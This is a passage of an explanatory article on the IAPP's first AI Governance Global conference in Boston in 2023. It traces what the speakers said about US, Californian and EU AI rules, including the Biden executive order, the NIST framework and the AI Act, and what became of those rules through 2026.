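# The IAPP's first AI Governance Global conference, Boston, 2023

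## How a privacy association came to hold an AI conference in 2023

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) held its first conference on the governance of artificial intelligence, AI Governance Global 2023, in Boston, Massachusetts, from 31 October to 3 November 2023. About 1,200 people attended. In its own report on the event that week, the IAPP presented the conference as the first of its kind because it dealt with AI governance as a profession. Researchers had been running conferences on AI ethics and fairness for years, but this one had a new audience of people whose job is to see that an organisation follows the rules.

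Much of the interest in the conference since then comes from its date. On the Monday of that week President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and two days later ministers and company heads met in England for an international summit on AI safety. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was still being negotiated. Speakers in Boston were discussing rules that were either days old or not yet final, and three years later readers can compare much of what they expected with what happened. The conference was also the first in a series. It moved to Brussels in 2024, where the IAPP put attendance at over 600, returned to Boston in September 2025, and shared a programme with the association's autumn privacy conference in Seattle in October 2026.

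### Privacy work and AI governance

The IAPP was founded in 2000 and is a not-for-profit membership association with offices in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. In 2023 it represented about 80,000 people in privacy and data protection, according to InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?* It offers conferences, training and certification. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) describes the certificates as meant for job-seekers in sectors that must comply with data protection rules.

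The profession exists because of those rules. Laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, require organisations to justify what they do with personal data. Someone inside the organisation, such as a chief privacy officer, a data protection officer or an in-house lawyer, has to produce that justification. One standard tool is the impact assessment, in which privacy staff work out, before a company launches a product or changes its strategy, how the plan would affect the data it holds, including personal information. Bloomberg Law identified this as a tool that could also be used for AI systems.

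In the IAPP's usage of 2023, "AI governance" meant the policies, roles, assessments and checks by which an organisation decides how it builds, buys and uses AI. In politics the term has a wider sense that covers treaties and statutes. The association's manifesto on the subject, *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, assigns the work to a trained workforce that keeps AI systems in line with laws still taking shape. *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* (Castic and Ruehr, 2023), written by two lawyers who attended the Boston conference, reports that a programme at many companies consisted of some or all of these: a committee drawn from several departments, a set of principles and policies, AI impact assessments, tests for fairness, and training for the staff who develop or buy AI.

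A privacy officer would recognise everything on that list except the fairness tests, which point to a real difference between the two jobs. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and had its chief executive on a panel in Boston, illustrated the difference with a financial app that collects its customers' personal data. If the company reuses the data for advertising without consent, it has a privacy problem, which a privacy review ought to catch. If the company trains a model on the same data to predict who will default on a loan, the model may pick up a bias against some group and pass it on to other systems. Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023), in *Credo AI's Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, add that the same facial recognition model can be fairly harmless for unlocking a phone but a threat to civil liberties in police surveillance. A review of the data alone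 would miss both the bias and the threat to civil liberties, so somebody has to review the model and the particular use. Credo AI had a commercial reason to stress this, since it sells tools for such reviews, but its examples are valid regardless.

### From Washington in April to Boston in November

The IAPP was interested in AI before ChatGPT. Its Australian and New Zealand summit had a panel on AI and accountability in 2019, and its annual leadership retreat in July 2022 collected material on responsible AI from 120 privacy specialists, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Report Summary*. But AI was still a side interest for most members. When the IAPP surveyed privacy departments about their strategic priorities in 2022, AI governance ranked ninth on average, and a year later it ranked second, according to IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2023).

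Much of that change was already visible at the Global Privacy Summit, the IAPP's large spring meeting, in Washington in April 2023. In *Reporting from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit*, a lawyer's dispatch from the first day, Katz (2023) reports that everyone there was talking about AI. The keynote speaker Nina Schick, an author on generative AI, told the audience that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days and a hundred million in two months. Later, a co-rapporteur of the AI Act in the European Parliament, a former head of legal at the Italian data protection authority and a White House official discussed how to govern the technology. The Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT the week before, while it investigated how OpenAI, its developer, had gathered Italians' data. Hours before the session, Canada's privacy commissioner had announced a separate investigation.

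These two cases partly explain why a privacy association took up AI. Both authorities were privacy regulators, and they could act without an AI statute. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, made a related argument in his keynote. He said that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already applied to AI, and that the belief that AI was unregulated mainly helped companies with no interest in complying. LaCasse (2023), in *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices*, quotes him as saying "there is no AI carveout." If Bedoya was right, compliance staff already had AI duties without any new law from Congress.

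The summit also offered an all-day workshop on AI governance. Alexander Macgillivray, a White House technology official who spoke at the summit, said that fast-moving technology was forcing privacy professionals to take on more responsibility for people's civil rights. Some of them welcomed the added responsibility. In *GPS 2023*, written for the IAPP's site, privacy specialists Moens and Selby (2023) treated the risks of AI tools as an opportunity for their profession.

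Five weeks later, on 10 May 2023, the IAPP (2023) announced an AI Governance Center, a unit that would offer a newsletter, training, a certificate and an annual conference, with the first conference in Boston that November. The IAPP told members in a letter that its board had approved the center unanimously. The center's seventeen-member advisory board included five chief privacy officers (from Microsoft, Google, IBM, eBay and the sports retailer Fanatics), three academics, three law firm partners, and one official each from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's media and technology regulator.

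J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, told the business news site Tech Brew that principles and risk frameworks were essential but worth nothing without people inside organisations to carry them out. He said privacy staff had "massively transferable skills" for that work, but also had gaps in algorithmic bias, fairness, testing for discriminatory outcomes and, further from privacy, content moderation and intellectual property. Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance* quotes him promising that the association would "stay in our lane" while it professionalised the new field. Because his list extended well beyond privacy, the limits of the association's role remained unclear.

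Hughes had survey evidence, but it was weaker than he suggested when he told Tech Brew that privacy leaders were already being given responsibility for AI risk in over half of cases. The survey, which the IAPP ran with the consultancy FTI, found that over 50% of respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and that over 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The first figure excludes organisations that had not started, and building on a privacy programme doesn't necessarily mean putting the privacy chief in charge. None of this makes the finding wrong, but the IAPP had an interest in it because it was about to sell training and a certificate to the people its survey showed to be in demand.

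In July the association devoted its two-day leadership retreat in Portsmouth to AI. The guests included the head of legal at the Quebec AI institute Mila and a Canadian government director of AI policy. A columnist who wrote about the retreat for the IAPP's Canadian readers had the impression that many organisations were giving their chief privacy officer oversight of AI projects. That agrees with Hughes, although it comes from the same circle of people.

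The IAPP's autumn conference in San Diego, at the start of October, was partly a preview of Boston. Hughes opened it with a story about how brakes made it possible to build fast cars. Zweifel-Keegan (2023), in *Notes from the IAPP Managing Director, Washington DC, 6 Oct. 2023*, reports the moral Hughes drew, that safety feeds innovation and that the time had come to professionalise AI governance. On 12 October, three weeks before the main sessions in Boston, the IAPP (2023) named Ashley Casovan as the center's first managing director. She came from outside the privacy profession, having headed the Responsible AI Institute and, before that, led work on the Canadian government's policy for responsible AI.

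### The conference and its audience

The IAPP held the conference at the Omni Boston Hotel at the Seaport. Training and workshops began on Tuesday 31 October, and the main sessions ran on Thursday 2 and Friday 3 November. The listing on The Boston Calendar cited the association's 23 years of privacy guidance as its qualification for AI governance.

About 1,200 people attended the conference. Transcend's *The future of AI governance* (2023), which the president of a privacy software company wrote after speaking there, gives "nearly 1,200 attendees", and the legal reporter Isha Marathe wrote that the conference "maxed out at 1,200". Marathe's wording suggests that the conference was full, in which case the figure reflects the venue's capacity as much as demand, but it could also just mean that attendance peaked at that number.

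They included lawyers, technologists and technology policy advisers to various countries, according to Marathe's *In Case You Missed It* (2023). The programme had a similar mix, with officials from the White House, the US Commerce Department, California's privacy agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and a panel of software vendors on AI in the enterprise. The AI Regulation Chair, a university research group, described the selection of its two panels as highly competitive in its announcement, *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 2/2* (2023).

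Existing ties to the IAPP helped people get onto the programme, which included at least six of the center's seventeen advisers. On 3 November the podcast SHIFT recorded an episode before a live audience with privacy executives from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta (SHIFT, *Live*, 2023), all of whom except the Meta executive sat on the center's advisory board. The organiser of a panel on AI alignment and European law was also an adviser, as were two of the four speakers in a session on what the profession was missing. *IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology's page for that session, lists the other two speakers as CDT's policy counsel and the chief tech equity officer of the National Fair Housing Alliance.

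The best-known speaker came from outside this circle. In a newsletter of early October the IAPP (2023) announced a keynote by Dame Jacinda Ardern, who had stepped down as prime minister of New Zealand that year, and introduced her through the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments against terrorist and violent extremist content online. After a gunman attacked worshippers in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the killing live, Ardern approached President Macron of France, and within two months they had launched the Call. Governments and technology companies signed it, and civil society groups took part, because Ardern considered existing bodies unequipped for the problem. An excerpt in The Living Library puts the membership at more than 120. The Call was an apt precedent for an association whose members carry out their employers' promises, because it was a voluntary agreement that bound companies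 to specific actions. The Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Jacinda Ardern* notes that she had also taken up a fellowship in technology governance at Harvard Law School.

It is harder to establish what Ardern told the audience. Transcend names her among the day's speakers but does not describe her speech, and Castic and Ruehr do not mention it. She had published her views five months earlier in a *Washington Post* article of 9 June 2023, which NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI* excerpts. Ardern wrote that she was no AI expert and would leave the details of oversight to others, and she focused on how to develop it. She argued that the technology was moving too fast for any single regulatory fix and that government could not do the job alone. The only option she saw was collaboration on the Christchurch model, with AI developers included. She also dismissed open letters,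 presumably thinking of that spring's letter calling for a pause in AI research. She may have said much the same in Boston, but the article is not evidence that she did. She has stayed involved with AI, and LawZero's *Jacinda Ardern* lists her on the team page of the AI safety non-profit.

### The week of the conference

*A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP's Washington office, describes participants in Boston hearing about one government announcement after another on the sidelines of the conference that week.

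- Days before: the United Nations named a new advisory board on AI.
- Monday 30 October: President Biden signed the executive order, which directs federal action in eight areas by the White House's own count. The G7 group of large economies issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- Tuesday 31 October: training began in Boston.
- Wednesday 1 November: the UK opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and published the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Meridian's *Code Breakers* counts 29 countries as signatories; one of the 29 is the European Union. In Washington the Office of Management and Budget released draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.
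- Thursday 2 November: the main sessions opened in Boston as the UK summit ended. The US and the UK each announced an AI safety institute in the course of the week.
- Friday 3 November: the Boston conference closed.

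## What US officials said about AI rules, and what became of them

Three officials spoke on the Boston panel about US policy. Nik Marda was chief of staff of the technology division at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Russell Hanser was from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet. Vinhcent Le sat on the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). Nancy Libin, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, moderated. At the time, the NTIA had only a draft of its report on AI accountability, and California had not formally proposed its rules on risk assessment.

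### The White House's plan

Marda said that President Biden wanted to "pull every lever across the federal government," and sorted the levers into four groups, according to the IAPP's report of the panel:

- voluntary commitments, which the administration had obtained from 15 leading AI companies earlier in 2023
- executive action, meaning the new order and the draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI
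- a call for Congress to pass bipartisan legislation
- work with other governments, through the G7 and the Bletchley Declaration

Of these, only executive action could create binding duties on the president's decision alone, but some people in Boston overestimated it. Transcend's recap of the software vendors' panel calls the order "groundbreaking legislation" and says that it makes AI developers share safety test results with the government. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, whereas legislation is passed by Congress. The order rests on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already grant, and the next president can cancel it. The duty to share test results was also much narrower than the recap implies.

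### What the executive order required

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), tells federal agencies to write guidance, produce reports or hire people. The main duty on private companies, in section 4.2, relies on the Defense Production Act, an older law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model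 from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Few companies in the Boston audience are likely to have worked on that scale.

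Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, mattered to more of them because it could affect any company that sold to the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 150 days to issue guidance to agencies. The guidance had to set minimum practices for any use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as checking the quality of the data, testing for discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, and letting a human reconsider an adverse decision. It also had to include recommendations on applying those practices to AI that agencies buy and on independently checking vendors' claims about their products. OMB then had another 180 days to develop a way to make agencies' contracts comply with the guidance.

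Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags suspicious claims. The agency has to test the software for discrimination, but only the vendor knows how the model was built and on what data. So the agency requires the vendor by contract to hand over documentation and allow tests. The vendor's duty comes from the contract rather than the order itself. The vendor will probably find it cheaper to build one well-documented product than a separate version for the government. Marda summed this up by saying that government can lead by example.

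### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders at once, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Congress had passed no general AI law in the meantime, so the reporting duty's only statutory basis was the Defense Production Act, which does not mention AI models. The White House issued a replacement order that same week, telling officials to write an AI action plan and review everything agencies had done under the old order.

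The part that relied on government purchasing lasted better. In April 2025 OMB issued new guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, which kept the chief AI officers introduced by Biden's order and still set minimum practices for high-impact uses. When the IAPP's conference returned to Boston that September, a Justice Department lawyer and two lawyers from private firms discussed the change in a session titled *Reporting Live from the Changing Tides of AI Governance* (2025).

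Voluntary commitments also continued after the administration that started them left office. Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that President Trump gathered technology executives in September 2026 to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. An order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, which Biden's order had used. Existing contracts and regulations keep their wording. The order also asked for proposed legislative language within 60 days, so the statutory term may change as well.

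### The NTIA's comments on accountability

Hanser spoke about how people outside a company can hold it accountable for its AI. The NTIA had asked the public that question in April 2023, and by June it had received roughly 1,447 written answers, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Hanser said that was "a lot for us."

He took three main points from them. People need more information about AI systems, even though the mathematics is hard to explain, and they need it in standard forms such as model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Someone independent has to evaluate some systems, including when the company would rather they didn't. Makers must face consequences if their systems don't work as they say, whether customers leave, courts award damages or a regulator steps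 in. Hanser also warned that there were too few trained auditors with enough computing power to test large systems, and he expected that the government would have to invest. Marda agreed about the workforce and pointed to the order's provisions on training and immigration.

The NTIA published its final report, the *AI Accountability Policy Report*, on 27 March 2024. It arranges Hanser's three points as a chain in which information makes evaluation possible and evaluation leads to consequences. The order matters because auditors can test little without access to the system, and their findings change nothing unless someone has to act on them. Some of the eight recommendations went further than Hanser had in Boston. The NTIA wanted agencies to require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, in certain cases before release. It also proposed national registries of high-risk uses and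 of incidents, and wanted every federal contractor and grantee to follow sound AI governance practices in government-funded work.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected on the day of publication. In a statement in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that US businesses should spend money on AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster to changing technology. Audits do cost money, and in 2024 there were no agreed standards for them. But voluntary frameworks do not address Hanser's point about evaluations that a company would prefer to avoid, because the company will not volunteer for them.

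The report's recommendations could take effect only if agencies used their powers or Congress granted new ones, and the administration that published it left office within ten months. The self-regulation framework of September 2026 is much closer to what Omaar wanted than to mandatory audits.

### The NIST framework and a worked example

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework came up throughout the panel, and Castic and Ruehr noted that it also came up in much of the rest of the conference. NIST, a Commerce Department institute that develops technical standards, released it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size or sector. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other three can be applied to one system at a time.

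Take a company that wants to use AI to screen applicants for jobs in its call centre.

- **Govern:** The company decides who answers for hiring software, who must review it before purchase, and who has the authority to switch it off.
- **Map:** Staff write down what the tool does, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The vendor trained it on records of past hires, so it may have learned to mark down people with gaps in their careers, who are more often women.
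- **Measure:** The company runs the tool on 400 old applications, half from men and half from women. It passes 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.
- **Manage:** The company has to act on the result. It might ask the vendor to remove career gaps from the scoring and then repeat the test, have a recruiter read every rejected application, or drop the tool. If it goes ahead, it keeps measuring, because next year's applicants may differ from last year's.

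The 0.8 figure comes from employment law. The framework sets no pass mark, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. That makes the framework easy to adopt, but two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

Other parts of government could give the framework the force it lacked. Biden's order told OMB to draw its minimum practices partly from the framework. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Officials were then to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. Libin said on the panel that American government can be messy, but that its parts do use one another's guidance.

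The framework stayed in place after Biden's order was revoked, though NIST is now rewriting it. The order had also called for a companion document on generative AI within 270 days, and NIST published it on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. A year later the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. In summer 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, and version 1.0 was still in use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which would help operators choose risk management practices. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the features of a trustworthy system. It is unclear how much of that the revision will keep, which matters for tests like the one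 in the example.

### California's risk assessment rules

Le said that the NIST framework had been "very instrumental in shaping our risk assessment requirements", which were still a draft. CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), prepared for a board meeting that September, opens with a notice that formal rulemaking had not begun. Le also told the audience not to expect state-level guidance soon. The board did not vote on final rules until 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 23 September.

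Businesses must now assess the risk before using personal information in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy, as FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) explains. They must regularly send the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) information about their assessments, and provide the full reports if the agency or the state's attorney general asks. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses have until 1 April 2028 to submit the first summaries and attestations. Separate requirements for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people start on 1 January 2027.

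The agency narrowed those requirements before finalizing them. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* notes that the final version dropped references to "artificial intelligence" from the provisions on automated decisions. The requirements apply only to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to Hooper Lundy's *CPPA Agency Finalizes New CCPA Regulations*. They would probably cover the call-centre employer if its tool rejected applicants outright, but perhaps not if a recruiter made a real decision each time.

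Le sat on the board, so his remark is good evidence that NIST's ideas shaped the 2023 draft, but it can't show how much of that influence remained two years later. Whatever remained is now state law and will stay in force even if NIST removes the same ideas from its own framework.

### Algorithmic disgorgement

The Boston sessions also covered disgorgement, a legal penalty that required no new AI law. Castic and Ruehr listed it among the threats companies should take seriously, and expected that US regulators might seek it more often. Disgorgement means giving up what one has gained by wrongdoing. Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete a model or algorithm because a company built it with unlawfully obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from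 Facebook users.

The case of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, shows how it works. The FTC alleged that Everalbum switched on face recognition by default for most users, with no way to turn it off, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The January 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed with its users' pictures. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed a year later that it had done so.

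The reasoning is that much of the value of the photos ends up in the model. A company that deletes the photos but keeps the model keeps most of what it gained, and a fine may cost it less than the model is worth. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. He contrasted this with earlier settlements in which Google and Facebook kept the technology in question.

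The forecast by Castic and Ruehr looked sound seven weeks after the Boston conference, when the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid on 19 December 2023. Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the proposed order required the company to delete photos, videos and the models derived from them. But the main complaint was about how Rite Aid had used the system. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article on the remedy, criticises its expansion to such cases and argues that deletion is often inappropriate. The objection has force here because, although deleting a model takes away an unlawful gain, a shop could buy another and misidentify customers just as often unless the order also restricts what it does next.

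The FTC has since become more reluctant to order companies to delete data and algorithms. On 30 March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid and its owner, Match, over photos that OkCupid had passed to the AI company Clarifai, which used them to develop face recognition. As in the Everalbum case, the users did not know that their photos were being used this way. According to ComplexDiscovery, the settlement carries no fine and centres on a 20-year order that bans misrepresenting data practices and requires a decade of record-keeping and reporting. On the same day Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained available. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* took this as a sign that the remedy might disappear.

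ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* notes that OkCupid and Clarifai had no formal agreement, and recommends that companies sharing data with AI vendors use written contracts that limit how a vendor may use the data and specify when it must delete them. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to compliancehub.wiki, the company nonetheless certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the three million photos, and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted every model trained on them.

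## What European speakers said about the AI Act and privacy law, and what became of it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The member states agreed on their version in the Council in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. When the Boston conference opened, the three institutions were still negotiating the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. They had met for about 18 hours in late October without finishing.

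All three versions sorted uses of AI by risk. The Act would ban a few uses, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result). High-risk uses would be legal but subject to strict duties. The IAPP's guide to the negotiations (2023) listed eight high-risk areas: critical infrastructure, biometric identification, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Uses with limited risk would mainly have to be transparent, and the rest would face few duties or none. When a German research initiative tried to classify more than 100 AI systems under the draft, it could not place about 40% of them. Foundation models were also hard to classify because a model that can do many tasks has no single use.

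### Kai Zenner's forecast

Kai Zenner was head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and was closely involved in the AI Act talks. He told the Boston audience there was a 50-50 chance of a final text before the European elections of June 2024. More than 100 lines were still open, according to the IAPP (2023) report of the session. Some concerned major questions such as police use of AI, and others were technical points that negotiators had "parked" to keep the larger talks moving.

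The next meeting, on 6 December, was in effect the deadline. Lawyer-linguists had to check any agreed text and translators had to put it into the EU's languages before Parliament could vote, which would take most of the time left. If negotiators missed the date, Zenner expected a delay until early 2025. He could imagine them settling the main political points in December, then working through the technical details until the first week of February. A law finished that way would have "some flaws" and need a lot of guidance from the Commission, he said.

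The odds changed twice within two weeks. France and Germany asked to withdraw the planned rules on foundation models, arguing that they would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral, and Parliament's negotiators left the meeting. Zenner later told the IAPP in Brussels that he would have put the chance at zero or 10% that day. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50-50. Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament leading the negotiations, said they had reserved all of 6 December and, if necessary, the night.

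They took longer than that, reaching a political deal late on 8 December 2023. The member states' ambassadors approved the finished text on 2 February 2024, Parliament voted for it in March, and the Council did so in May. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the signature to 13 June, four days after the elections ended, and publication to 12 July.

One outcome can't show whether 50-50 was the right estimate, but Zenner described the route accurately, down to the first week of February. He was also right about the flaws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, replaces the definition of a "safety component" because the original was too unclear for companies to tell whether their systems were high-risk. It also makes a technical correction to the article on conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale.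 The Commission has also had to publish guidelines on the banned practices and even on what counts as an AI system.

### From the open points to the adopted text

Zenner reported that negotiators had added criteria to Article 6 that would let companies "opt out, or justify" that a system was not high-risk, including in employment. The final Act kept this option. Under Article 6(3), a system used in one of the eight high-risk areas is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that copies details from CVs into a standard form could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants almost certainly could not, because the Act always treats profiling of individuals in these areas as high-risk.

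The company makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but shortened the registration form. Since every vendor would prefer to be exempt, the effect of these duties will depend largely on how often the authorities ask for the assessments.

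**Foundation models.** In Boston, Zenner described a "two-tiered approach" with "very basic obligations" as already agreed. The French and German objection soon showed that this was premature. Parliament and the Council had also started with very different proposals. Parliament's draft would have required all providers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, bring in independent experts and test extensively, whereas the Council wanted the Commission to write tailored rules 18 months after the Act took effect.

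The adopted Act does have two tiers, though only the lower one is fairly described as "very basic". Providers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

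**Risks to democracy.** Parliament wanted companies to consider risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights. Zenner said there was strong opposition, and asked how an organisation could tell whether an AI system endangered democracy. "I will say that is rather difficult," he said. His doubt is reasonable, because there is no measurement of harm to democracy equivalent to the two pass rates that could be compared for the hiring tool in the NIST example.

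The opponents mostly got their way. Democracy appears in the Act's statement of purpose, but the risk assessment for high-risk systems covers only health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of the largest models, however, have to attempt the kind of assessment Zenner thought so difficult, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole".

**Credit scoring.** Zenner also warned of "gray" areas in the list of banned uses and indicated that credit scoring would count as social scoring under the draft at the time. That would have outlawed a routine part of lending. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk, which makes it legal under conditions. The ban on social scoring now covers scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment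 in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Lenders can probably still rely on repayment history, but marking people down for their social life might break the ban.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European base. Critics consider this inefficient. Zenner said Parliament wanted to learn from it by centralising enforcement of the AI Act, but member states did not want to lose their powers.

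Under the deal, the Commission, through its new AI Office, alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions for some sectors, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect companies and fine them. Parliament has therefore ended up with more central enforcement than it obtained in 2023, at least over the biggest companies. National authorities still supervise other uses, such as a bank using another company's AI to assess borrowers.

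### The timetable in December 2026

In its 2023 guide, the IAPP expected the Act to take effect between late 2025 and early 2026. The Act has instead come into application in stages, and the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
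|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
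| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight areas (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The two postponements come from the 2026 amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what a general phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" requires. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

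The delay will have effects beyond 2027. A vendor that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. That gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them significantly.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. This is fair to the high-risk rules, whose content is largely unchanged, but less fair to the rest of the amendment, which added a ban and enlarged the AI Office's powers. The amendment also weakened a duty that matters to anyone who sells or organises staff training. Companies no longer have to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it sufficiently, only to take measures that support their learning. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter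 into force* (2026) points out that the amendment did not postpone the bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

### Whether generative AI can survive the GDPR

Privacy law was already in force, and two of the European panels were about how it applied to the newest models. Both are known from their announcements, which describe what was planned rather than what was said. Théodore Christakis, director of the AI Regulation Chair, organised the first, "Can Generative AI Survive the GDPR?", for the afternoon of 2 November. The other listed speakers were the head of AI at the French privacy regulator CNIL, a senior privacy lawyer from Google and a former member of the European Data Protection Supervisor's cabinet. According to *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 1/2* (2023), they were to discuss whether "legitimate interest" could justify training language models on personal data.

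The question matters because the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known, but a developer that copies billions of web pages can't ask everyone who appears on them. Legitimate interest requires no consent. Instead the developer has to pass three tests:

1. It has a lawful, clearly defined and real interest. Offering a chatbot to help users can count.
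2. It needs the personal data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

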